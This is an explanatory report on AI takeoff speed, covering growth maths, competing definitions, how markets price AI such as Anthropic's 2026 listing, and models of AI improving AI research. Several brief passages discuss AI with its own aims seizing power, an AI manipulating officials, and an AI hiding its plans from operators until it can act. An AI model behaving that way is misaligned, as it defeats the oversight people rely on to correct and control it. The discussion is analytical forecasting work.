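# AI takeoff speed: how forecasters and markets price the chance of an economy run largely by AI

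## The basic ideas of growth, probability and price

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from making a modest contribution to research and the economy to doing most of the work. Takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. If AI systems came to run large parts of the economy, including writing software, designing products and managing firms, the change could take decades, a few years, or conceivably months. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about how long it would take and whether it will happen at all. Because a takeoff would change the value of nearly everything investors own, some economists use bond yields and share prices to infer what investors expect.

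Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives its revenue as $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and world output as $118 trillion for 2025. Anthropic's revenue was therefore about 0.04 per cent of nine months' world output. Even this overstates the company's share, because revenue includes what a firm pays its suppliers and output statistics do not. Investors who pay $1.5 trillion for such a business are mostly paying for growth, but it is hard to work out from the price how much growth they expect and how likely they think it is.

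### Steady growth and accelerating growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. The doubling time, meaning the time it takes to double, is the easiest way to get a feel for such growth. For an annual growth rate *g*, written as a decimal, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). Small-looking differences in *g* matter a great deal:

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
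|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

World economic growth is close to the top row of the table. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts it at 3.5 per cent in 2025 and expects 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At those rates, output doubles every 20 to 23 years.

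These forecasts do not include a takeoff, although AI already affects them. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) describes AI-driven demand as lifting the countries in the technology's supply chain. This demand is spending on chips and other equipment, which raises output much as any other investment boom would. The IMF said in October that it "remains to be seen" whether AI will also make the economy more productive, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026).

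AI could raise output in different ways, which might be hard to tell apart in the first few years. The mildest is a one-off gain. Suppose AI makes the world 20 per cent more productive over a decade and then adds nothing further. Growth would be nearly 5 per cent a year instead of 3 for that decade, then fall back. Another is a lasting rise in the growth rate, say from 3 per cent a year to 10. The economy would still grow exponentially, but it would double about every seven years.

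The third is growth whose rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 24 years, the next 12, then 6, 3 and 1.5. After 46.5 years the economy is 32 times its original size. With a steady 24-year doubling time it would be not quite 4 times as large. The sum 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … stays below 48 however many terms are added, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into 48 years. Gentler acceleration also leads to a finite limit. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time of the previous one, and the first takes *T* years, all the doublings together take *T* / (1 − *r*) years. With *r* at 0.9 and *T* at 24, that is 240 years. No real economy becomes infinite, so the pattern must break down by then because energy, materials or something else runs short. But the economy could grow enormously before that happened,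 with most of the growth coming near the end and nothing unusual visible during the first 24-year doubling.

### When, how fast and how much

People often confuse three questions about advanced AI: when it will arrive, how fast things will change around that time, and how much of the economy it will end up running.

Discussions of *timelines* are about when an event will happen, usually the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Here, AGI means AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. Forecasters use many other definitions, some much easier to meet than others, so two people who give different dates may be predicting different events.

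*Takeoff speed* is the pace of change, which is separate from the date AGI arrives. Two forecasters might both expect AGI in 2035. One thinks AI will already do a third of all office work by 2032 and that its share will keep rising for fifteen years after 2035. The other expects AI to remain a handy assistant until 2034 and to do most office work by 2036. A government or a pension fund would prepare differently for each forecast. A forecaster can also expect AGI soon with a slow takeoff, or late with a fast one. Researchers define "fast" and "slow" in competing ways, and the best-known economic definition is based on how soon world output doubles.

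The *capabilities takeoff* is the improvement in AI systems' abilities during this period, and the *impact takeoff* is the growth in their effect on the world, especially on economic output. For example, a laboratory might build a system that can do any office job, but hardly any offices might use it that year.

The last question is how much of the economy's work AI will eventually do, which a forecast of AGI by some year does not answer. AI could do nearly all scientific research but only half of the economy's work if the law reserves some decisions for people, robots remain poor at plumbing, or parents still prefer human teachers.

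*Transformative AI* means AI that changes economic growth or human survival on at least the scale of the industrial revolution. The definition includes survival because the change might be a catastrophe. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) consider both outcomes in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*: AI that serves human aims and speeds up growth, and AI with other aims that might drive humanity extinct. Because the term refers to an AI's effects rather than its abilities, AGI need not be transformative, at least at first, if it costs more to run than a human worker. A system well short of AGI could be transformative if it were good enough at one important thing, such as research.

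How much output follows from a given improvement in AI depends on an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. If a bakery buys 10 per cent more ovens, hires nobody, and bakes about 4 per cent more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to ovens is 0.4. If that figure held however many ovens the owner bought, doubling them would give 32 per cent more bread (2 to the power 0.4 is 1.32), and ten times the ovens would give only two and a half times the bread. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the same number of bakers could not keep all the ovens in use. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about the size of such elasticities. AI may multiply one input to research or production a thousandfold, but the elasticity determines whether output also rises a thousandfold or only several times.

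### From payoffs to prices

A share or a bond is a claim on future payments. The standard theory, as the Nobel Prize (2018) summarizes it for general readers, is that investors value an asset by the payments they expect from it, and give distant payments less weight than near ones. The price is then an average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability and discounted for time and risk.

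Investors discount future money using the *real interest rate*, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A bond that yields 4.5 per cent when investors expect 2.5 per cent inflation has a real rate of about 2 per cent. Traders measure changes in rates in *basis points*, each a hundredth of a percentage point, so a rise from 2 per cent to 2.25 per cent is 25 basis points. At a real rate of 2 per cent, $100 of today's purchasing power, paid thirty years from now, is worth $55 today. At 4 per cent it is worth $31. The value of companies whose profits lie mostly in the far future, as those of AI companies do, is therefore very sensitive to interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that expecting transformative AI would itself push real rates up. That would lower the present value of any given future profit.

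To see how investors might price a risky payment, imagine a share in an AI company whose only payment, ten years from now, will be $1,000 if a takeoff has happened by then and $50 if it has not. Investors think the chance of a takeoff is 10 per cent, so the average payoff is 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $50 = $145. Suppose also that a safe dollar, payable in ten years, costs 60 cents today. Multiplying $145 by 0.60 gives a price of $87.

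That calculation treats a dollar as equally useful in both futures, and it probably would not be. After a takeoff that has made everyone rich, one more dollar matters little to a shareholder. If the takeoff has killed everyone, it does not matter at all. Economists therefore give each possible future its own *discount factor*, which is what a dollar in that future is worth to investors today, before they allow for how likely that future is. The discount factor is low for futures in which investors expect to be rich or dead. Let it be 0.20 after a takeoff and 0.644 otherwise. (Weighted by their probabilities these average 0.60, so the safe dollar still costs 60 cents.) The price of the share is now

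0.1 × 0.20 × $1,000 + 0.9 × 0.644 × $50 = $20 + $29 = $49.

Nobody's opinion about AI has changed, and yet the price has fallen by more than two fifths.

An analyst who sees the price can run the example backwards to estimate what investors believe. An *implied probability* is the probability that would make a price correct, given stated assumptions about payoffs and discounting. If the analyst knows both payoffs but applies the same discount factor of 0.60 to each, the equation is 0.60 × [1,000*p* + 50(1 − *p*)] = 49, which gives a probability of about 3.3 per cent. The investors actually believed the probability was 10 per cent. The whole gap comes from the assumption that a dollar is worth the same in either future.

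Financial economists call the 3.3 per cent figure a market-based or risk-neutral probability, and central banks routinely calculate such figures. The Minneapolis Fed's *Market-Based Probabilities* uses the example of real estate, in which people value resources more highly after a large fall in prices than after a large rise. They therefore pay extra for assets that will provide money after a fall, which reverses the bias and makes the market-based probability of a fall higher than the probability they actually believe in. Home insurance works the same way, since a household pays more for fire cover than the chance of a fire multiplied by the damage. The same could happen with a takeoff. If investors feared that AI would take their salaries and enrich only the owners of AI companies, they would value a dollar in that future highly and might pay more than $87 for the share. The direction of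 the error therefore depends on what kind of takeoff investors have in mind.

Discount factors also change from month to month. The economist Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize for work on asset prices, assumed a constant discount factor in his original study and found that share prices fluctuated far more than the theory could explain. One possible explanation, according to the Nobel summary, is that the discount factor varies over time, so prices could swing widely even if dividends were fairly stable.

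The weeks before Anthropic's listing seem to be a small example of this. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October prospective buyers thought the company was worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, which was news about payoffs. After the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 6.4 per cent on 5 November, the valuations under discussion fell to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. Investors had probably become less willing to hold risky shares of any kind, since it is hard to believe that the outlook for AI had changed by a tenth or more in those few days. But a fall in technology shares may also carry some news about AI.

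### Run rates

To value an AI company, investors also need some idea of the payoffs. They usually start from its revenue, which AI companies like to publish as a *run rate*, meaning a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that its run rate had passed $47 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, in statements that Willison (2026) collected on his blog. According to a Reuters Breakingviews report that Willison quotes, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, then adds a month's subscriptions multiplied by 12.

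A run rate reflects sales at one point in time. In *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report from the company's stock market filing that its actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Doubled, that is about $33 billion a year, well short of the $47 billion run rate, because sales were much smaller in January and February than in May. By the third quarter, the $47 billion figure was too low. Subtracting first-half revenue from the nine-month total leaves about $16.7 billion for July to September, or about $67 billion a year. When a company grows this fast, its run rate overstates recent revenue and may understate revenue in the near future, and it does not show when growth will slow.

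### How a forecast differs from a price

A forecaster who is asked about takeoff states a probability, which is meant to answer the question even if the question is vague or others doubt the number. A price depends jointly on probabilities, payoffs and investors' taste for risk, so very different combinations of these can produce the same price. The great advantage of prices is that investors lose money when they are wrong, whereas a forecaster who is wrong about 2040 loses at most some reputation, and not until 2040.

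The payoffs cause the most trouble when the asset is a share in one company. No listed security pays out specifically if AI comes to do most of the world's work. Anthropic's shares pay out if Anthropic makes profits, but in a takeoff a competitor might make them instead, or competition might drive prices so low that nobody does. Anthropic could also prosper as an ordinary, very large software company without a takeoff. The Paypers reports that the company was worth about $1.3 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. Investors might value it at $1.3 trillion because they are nearly certain of profits worth that much today, or because they see a one in ten chance of profits worth $13 trillion and a nine in ten chance of nothing. Nobody can tell from the share price alone which view investors hold, and only the second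 would need to involve a takeoff.

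## How fast and slow takeoff are defined

People who argue about takeoff speed often measure different things. Some look at how quickly AI systems improve, others at how quickly world output grows. The oldest dispute was more about whether one AI project would get far ahead of all the others than about speed. The answer would also determine whether one company's shareholders collected most of the gains or many companies shared them.

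### One project or many

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which now make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might become good enough at AI research to improve itself, and then improve so quickly that the rest of the world could not control it. This is called a hard takeoff or, informally, "foom". Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes the typical version, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time.

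Hanson doubted that any project, or any small group of projects, would get so far ahead. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which compares about a dozen uses of the term, points out that he still thought AI could make output double within months, even though his view is sometimes called "slow takeoff". He had in mind whole brain emulation, meaning software copies of human brains. He saw AI as something the economy uses, like electricity, and not as an invention that arrives on a particular day.

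### From human level to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines takeoff speed by how long it takes to get from an AI roughly as capable as a human to one that is strongly superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than all of present-day humanity put together. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom chose these ranges based on how much people could do in each. In a slow takeoff, governments could respond and researchers could test each system before building a stronger one. In a fast takeoff nobody could do much, so it would matter a great deal which project reached superintelligence first.

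Bostrom also gave a formula for the speed, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how difficult that is. Doubling the effort makes progress twice as fast if the difficulty stays the same, but no faster if the difficulty also doubles.

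Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, but it is hard to tell when that period starts and ends. AI will probably pass humans in some fields long before others, so there may be no single moment at which it reaches human level. His definition also leaves out anything that happens earlier, even if AI still well short of human level doubled world output over a decade. Tobias Baumann, whose proposal also appears in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, would instead measure how quickly autonomous AI's share of world economic activity rises, which doesn't require identifying such moments.

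### Christiano's output test

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought the disagreement about takeoff was mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and as fast otherwise. The rest of this report uses these common definitions unless otherwise noted. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the recent rate.

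Here are two invented growth paths. Output starts at 100 in both.

| Year | Growth, path A | Output, path A | Growth, path B | Output, path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 20% | 132 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 35% | 178 | 5% | 111 |
| 4 | 60% | 285 | 10% | 123 |
| 5 | 100% | 570 | 120% | 270 |

On both paths, the first one-year doubling comes in year 5. On path A, output had grown by a factor of 2.85 over the previous four years (1.10 × 1.20 × 1.35 × 1.60), so the takeoff is slow. On path B, it had grown by a factor of only 1.23 (1.03 × 1.03 × 1.05 × 1.10), so the takeoff is fast.

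The economy on the "slow" path is more than twice as large after five years. Christiano made the same point when he wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact, sooner. Yudkowsky objected in a 2021 chat with Christiano, published as *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, that this comparison works only if both paths reach superintelligence at the same date. The example above makes a similar assumption, since both paths reach their one-year doubling in the same year. Yudkowsky said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to come later, counting from today.

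The result can also depend on which doublings one compares. Christiano added that a slow takeoff would also have an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and path A fails that test. Output more than doubles over years 3 and 4 (1.35 × 1.60 = 2.16), but if growth was 3 per cent a year before year 1, output rose only 1.58 times in the eight years before year 3. Path A bends more sharply at the beginning than at the end, and the four-year test reflects only the end.

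Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* divides each doubling time of economic output by the next. Doubling times of 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, for example, give ratios of 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow, leaving a band in between. By his figures, the ratios for world output were mostly between 2 and 3 from 1100 to 1913, and have all been below 2 since then.

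Even the industrial revolution was slow by Christiano's standard. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found two, both before 3000 BC, and the earlier one coincides with the beginning of agriculture. Estimates of output for those millennia are little better than guesses, but a fast takeoff would have no precedent in recorded economic history.

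World output might never double within a year, even after AI has become very capable, and the test does not cover this case well. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls this "no takeoff", with annual growth of 30 per cent as a possible dividing line.

### Davidson's share of tasks

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff by what AI can do, as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

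In this definition, a cognitive task is any work that a human brain does or that someone could do remotely, so it includes a plumber diagnosing a leak but not turning the wrench. Tasks count in proportion to what people earned from them in 2020. "Readily" means organisations would find it profitable to reorganise their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Automating a task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. An AI that could do half of all cognitive tasks would not have automated them if the world's computers could run only one copy of it.

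Davidson admits that his starting point of 20 per cent is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving vehicles might be enough to reach 5 per cent, and by 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the world. His starting point corresponds to about $10 trillion a year of extra output, a fifth of the roughly $50 trillion that went to labour when world output was about $100 trillion.

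Both ends of this span concern what AI *could* do if organisations used it wherever it was profitable, so Davidson's main measure describes a capabilities takeoff, while Christiano's describes an impact takeoff. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says he thinks a fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can happen without the other. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable AI out of most workplaces and then ease over several decades, so that output grew gradually even though abilities had improved suddenly. Or firms might adopt each generation of AI more quickly than the last, so that the effects came quickly even though the abilities had built up over many years. In the extreme case, rules prevent almost all economic effects of AI until an AI with its own aims seizes power.

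Output can also lag behind AI capabilities because an economy needs more than thinking. Building a house, for example, takes bricks and land as well as design. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stayed the same. He considers the impact takeoff probably more important than the capabilities takeoff, and harder to forecast because more things affect it.

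### Continuous and sudden change

People often use "slow" to mean that AI improves without jumps. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that the researcher Katja Grace measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. If scores on a test had been rising by 2 points a year and a new system raised them by 20 at once, the jump would equal ten years of earlier progress. A takeoff is continuous if it stays roughly in line with what people would have expected from past progress.

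A continuous takeoff can still be over within a year. Suppose AI can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks on 1 January and its share rises by about 7 percentage points every month. By the end of December it can do all of them. The change is no bigger in any month than in the month before, but a company that sets its budget once a year would miss the entire takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but very steep.

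Davidson's model shows how takeoff could be fast without a sudden breakthrough. He assumes that AI improves continuously with research effort, and he defines takeoff as the period between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Its length depends on how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) it takes to train the second than the first, and on how fast effective compute grows. His best guess is that it takes 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten. If human effort alone adds half a factor of ten each year, takeoff lasts eight years. But he also thinks the gap could be as small as one factor of ten. A laboratory could close that gap in a year if it spent four times as much on a training run, bought chips with 25 per cent more computing power per dollar, and doubled the efficiency of its algorithms (4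 × 1.25 × 2 = 10). About a tenth of his simulated takeoffs last less than ten months.

In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong writer Raemon argues that a continuous takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sudden one, because AI would start helping to build better AI earlier. He prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp" to "slow" and "fast", and worries that policymakers who hear "slow" will think they have decades.

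### Why a slow takeoff would feel fast

Even Christiano's slow takeoff would feel fast. By Davidson's count, five-year average world economic growth last exceeded 5 per cent in 1974. He chose 20 per cent a year as the rate at which he expects people to struggle to keep up with events, and Path A reaches it in year 2. On that path, the economy would almost triple over the first four years, then double in the fifth. Christiano expected a world in which "everything is already going crazy" before anyone had built AGI.

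In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra reaches a similar conclusion by looking at physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress at the old human pace these fields would make each calendar year once AI could do all the scientists' thinking. On the fast view, centuries of progress might take months or even days. On the slow view, AI needs to automate its own physical supply chain first, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that most people who worry little about AI think research would speed up only modestly, if at all.

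*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that even steady progress in AI can produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. AI's share of the economy could grow smoothly for years while still too small to notice, then overtake everything else. In a reply to the post, a commenter who appears to be Christiano works out the boundary between slow and fast takeoff.

Suppose AI and people do the same work, so world output is what people produce plus what AI produces, and AI's output triples every year. If people's output stays at 1, world output first doubles within a year when AI starts the year producing as much as people, because the total goes from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 3 = 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI produced 1/81 as much as people and the total was about 1.01, so output almost doubled over those four years. A little growth in what people produce would complete that doubling,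 so this takeoff barely counts as slow.

If AI's part instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people (total output goes from 1.125 to 2.25). Output has risen by only about an eighth in the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. AI's growth rate is constant in both examples.

The reply lists several reasons why reality would differ. A takeoff would be slower because people and AI can make each other more productive, which would bring some of the gains forward, and because chips and buildings take time to produce. But AI companies might use much of their AI for further AI research, and AI progress could then speed up well before AI made much difference to ordinary output. Anthropic's run rate rose about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, far faster than a tripling per year, but one company's sales are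 a poor measure of AI's total output.

### Power before output

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that economic output is the wrong thing to watch. He is concerned with the "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. The AI abilities that bring about this point may differ from those that speed up the economy, and each would take effect after its own delay, so he sees no reason to expect the two to arrive together. Speeding up the world economy requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which might take far longer than winning a political struggle or persuading the authorities that an unsafe system is safe. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace office workers but could be cheap for a political faction.

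Kokotajlo describes two scenarios in which Christiano's test gives the wrong answer. In the first, profitable AI products and minor disasters alarm everyone for years before a dangerous system appears, but businesses are slow to adopt the technology, so growth jumps straight from 3 per cent to 300 per cent. This counts as a fast takeoff under the test, even though people had plenty of warning. In the second, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and quickly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon gets the people in charge to do what it wants, but it is too expensive to transform the economy, and output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This counts as a slow takeoff, even though the important events were over almost at once.

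Kokotajlo also cites the European powers, which controlled much of the world by 1700, when world output still seemed to be on its old trend. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by then, because Britain's population grew by 0.39 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14 per cent over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example was weaker than he had thought.

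Yudkowsky's main expectation in 2021 was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a worse version of any technology is easier to build and so comes first, and a slightly worse AGI would have almost as much impact as a full one. Yudkowsky agrees that worse versions come first but not that their impact would be similar. The Wright brothers' earlier machines, he argues, were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. Similarly, an AI that can hide nearly all of its plans will behave itself because its operators might catch it, but a slightly better one that can hide everything may act. He also expects regulators to limit the impact of weaker systems. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes up nearly all the time.

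Christiano answers that the historical record favours him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He considers the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument on the other side, since a small biological difference led to an enormous difference in power. But evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to do science, while companies do select AI systems for usefulness. Anthropic's sales support him on that point, as customers already pay heavily for systems well short of replacing all human work, but the sales are not evidence that such systems can double world output in four years.

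For bond yields and company profits, output remains the natural measure, because both depend on what the economy produces. Measuring output would also let people recognise a slow takeoff before it was over. On path A, output passes twice its starting level during year 4, before the one-year doubling begins. On path B, nobody could be sure until year 5 was mostly over, and the official figures would come even later. Davidson's share of tasks is closer to what AI can do, but he concedes that nobody has a straightforward way to measure it.

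| Definition | What it measures | Where the line falls | Readable in real time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky (2008) | The lead of one AI project over the rest | No number: one project outstrips the world, or many advance together | Partly; a project can keep its best system secret |
| Bostrom (2014) | Clock time from human-level AI to strong superintelligence | Slow: decades or centuries. Moderate: months or years. Fast: minutes to days | No; both end points are vague |
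| Christiano (2018) | Growth of world output | Slow if a four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling, otherwise fast | A slow takeoff yes, with a delay; a fast one only near its end |
| Davidson (2023) | Years from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100% | No fixed line; the answer is a number of years | Not directly; it needs a model or a proxy |
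| Grace (continuous or sudden) | Years of past progress that one advance equals | A matter of judgement | Yes, where a long and reliable trend exists |

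## How AI that improves AI research could speed itself up

The best-known explanation of how a fast takeoff could happen is the feedback loop behind Yudkowsky's "foom", in which AI keeps getting better at improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could design even better machines. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". AI researchers now call the loop recursive self-improvement.

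Good did not consider how hard each improvement would be to find, a difficulty Bostrom later called recalcitrance. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find as fast as the machines get better at finding them.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates both outcomes with an imaginary laboratory. Its fixed set of chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The ideas in the first two papers halve the computing power each researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes 6 papers and the one after that 18. The second doubling then takes 3 months and the third 4.5 months, and progress slows. Suppose instead that the second doubling takes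 only 3 papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and all of them together fit into 8 months. If the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, every doubling takes two months and efficiency grows exponentially.

### Jones's law with AI as the researcher

The economist Charles Jones published a general equation for this race between ability and difficulty in 1995, as part of a theory of economic growth. For AI, leaving out a constant, it is

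rate of improvement in *A* = *R*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training an equally good model takes half the computing power, and *R* is research effort.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to effort. Twice as many researchers usually find less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.8, doubling the researchers yields 74 per cent more discoveries. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is 1, a team of constant size adds the same absolute amount to *A* every year, which is a shrinking percentage as *A* grows. Steady percentage growth then requires a growing research effort. That seems to be normal, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of it from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors.

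Now let AI do the research. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

rate of improvement in *A* = *A*^λ · *A*^(1−β) = *A*^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *A*^(λ−β). If λ/β exceeds 1, this growth rate rises as *A* rises. Progress keeps speeding up even though the laboratory adds no people or chips, which is called self-sustaining acceleration. If λ/β is below 1, the growth rate falls and progress fades.

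Under the same equation, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, relative to the last | 0.87 times as long | the same | 1.15 times as long |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
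| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 20.9 months |
| First ten doublings together (about 1,000-fold) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10.1 years |
| All doublings together | 3.9 years | no limit | no limit |

With λ at 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after about 3.9 years. With λ at 0.8, it never reaches infinity, though the laboratory still gets a thousandfold improvement in a decade. The three cases would be hard to tell apart for the first year or so.

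The first column uses a λ above 1, although Jones's λ is at most 1. λ could be higher if better algorithms made each AI researcher cleverer as well as cheaper to run, so that research effort rose more than in proportion to *A*. The loop can also accelerate with a lower λ if β is lower still. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.83, the ratio is again 1.2 and the formula reaches infinity after about 4.6 years.

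The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that AI labour gets cheaper in a model of this kind, but no single AI gets more intelligent. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the AIs doing the research could also work on making their successors smarter and would presumably do whichever helped more.

### Three links in the loop

It is a strong assumption that research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues replace it with a more general condition, in which people, AI systems and experiments all contribute to research effort. Self-sustaining acceleration requires that

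return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

All three are elasticities. The return to research is λ/β, the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises if research effort rises by one per cent and stays at that level. When progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort grows by 10 per cent a year and efficiency by 15 per cent, the return is about 1.5.

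The response of research effort to AI capability measures how much extra research a laboratory gets from a better AI. An AI that writes code instantly but cannot judge which experiments are worth running will soon leave the laboratory waiting for its human staff to choose them. A shortage of computing power for experiments would also hold research back. The response also depends on how much the laboratory already relies on AI. Under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, it is proportional to the share of its research budget that the laboratory spends on running AI researchers, so a laboratory that spends 2 per cent gains little from an upgrade.

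The last factor is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling the computing power used for training, an effect other researchers have studied in detail. This assumption may overstate the gain for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. They cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones, so some of the benefit may have depended on the runs getting larger.

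Suppose the return to research is 1.5, a one per cent rise in capability adds 0.25 per cent to research effort, and a one per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency adds 2 per cent to capability. The product is 1.5 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.75, so progress slows even though the return to research is above 1. If AI then learns to choose experiments as well as run them, and the 0.25 becomes 0.5, the product is 1.5 and progress accelerates. In the simpler model, the last two factors always multiply to 1, so only the return to research, λ/β, mattered. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the real product has been below 1 so far but is rising.

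The product can also fall again after passing 1, especially if AI is good at only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI researchers can improve only the second. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Making it a hundred times cheaper cuts the total to $50.5 million. Overall efficiency can never quite double while the first process still costs $50 million. Progress might accelerate at first and then stall until AI also learned to improve the first process.

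Some algorithms can also be improved only so far. For instance, if the programs that carry out a model's calculations already use half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make them more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking whether a change worked takes few resources, such as in making an existing model run faster, and to help less in designing new kinds of model. They therefore think temporary "growth spurts" are likely, which observers might easily mistake for the start of an explosion.

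### How big and fast a software explosion might be

Eth and Davidson ask whether AI progress would accelerate if AI could do every part of AI research and the supply of chips then stopped growing. They call such an acceleration a software intelligence explosion. It could be especially fast because it would not require building new factories or chips.

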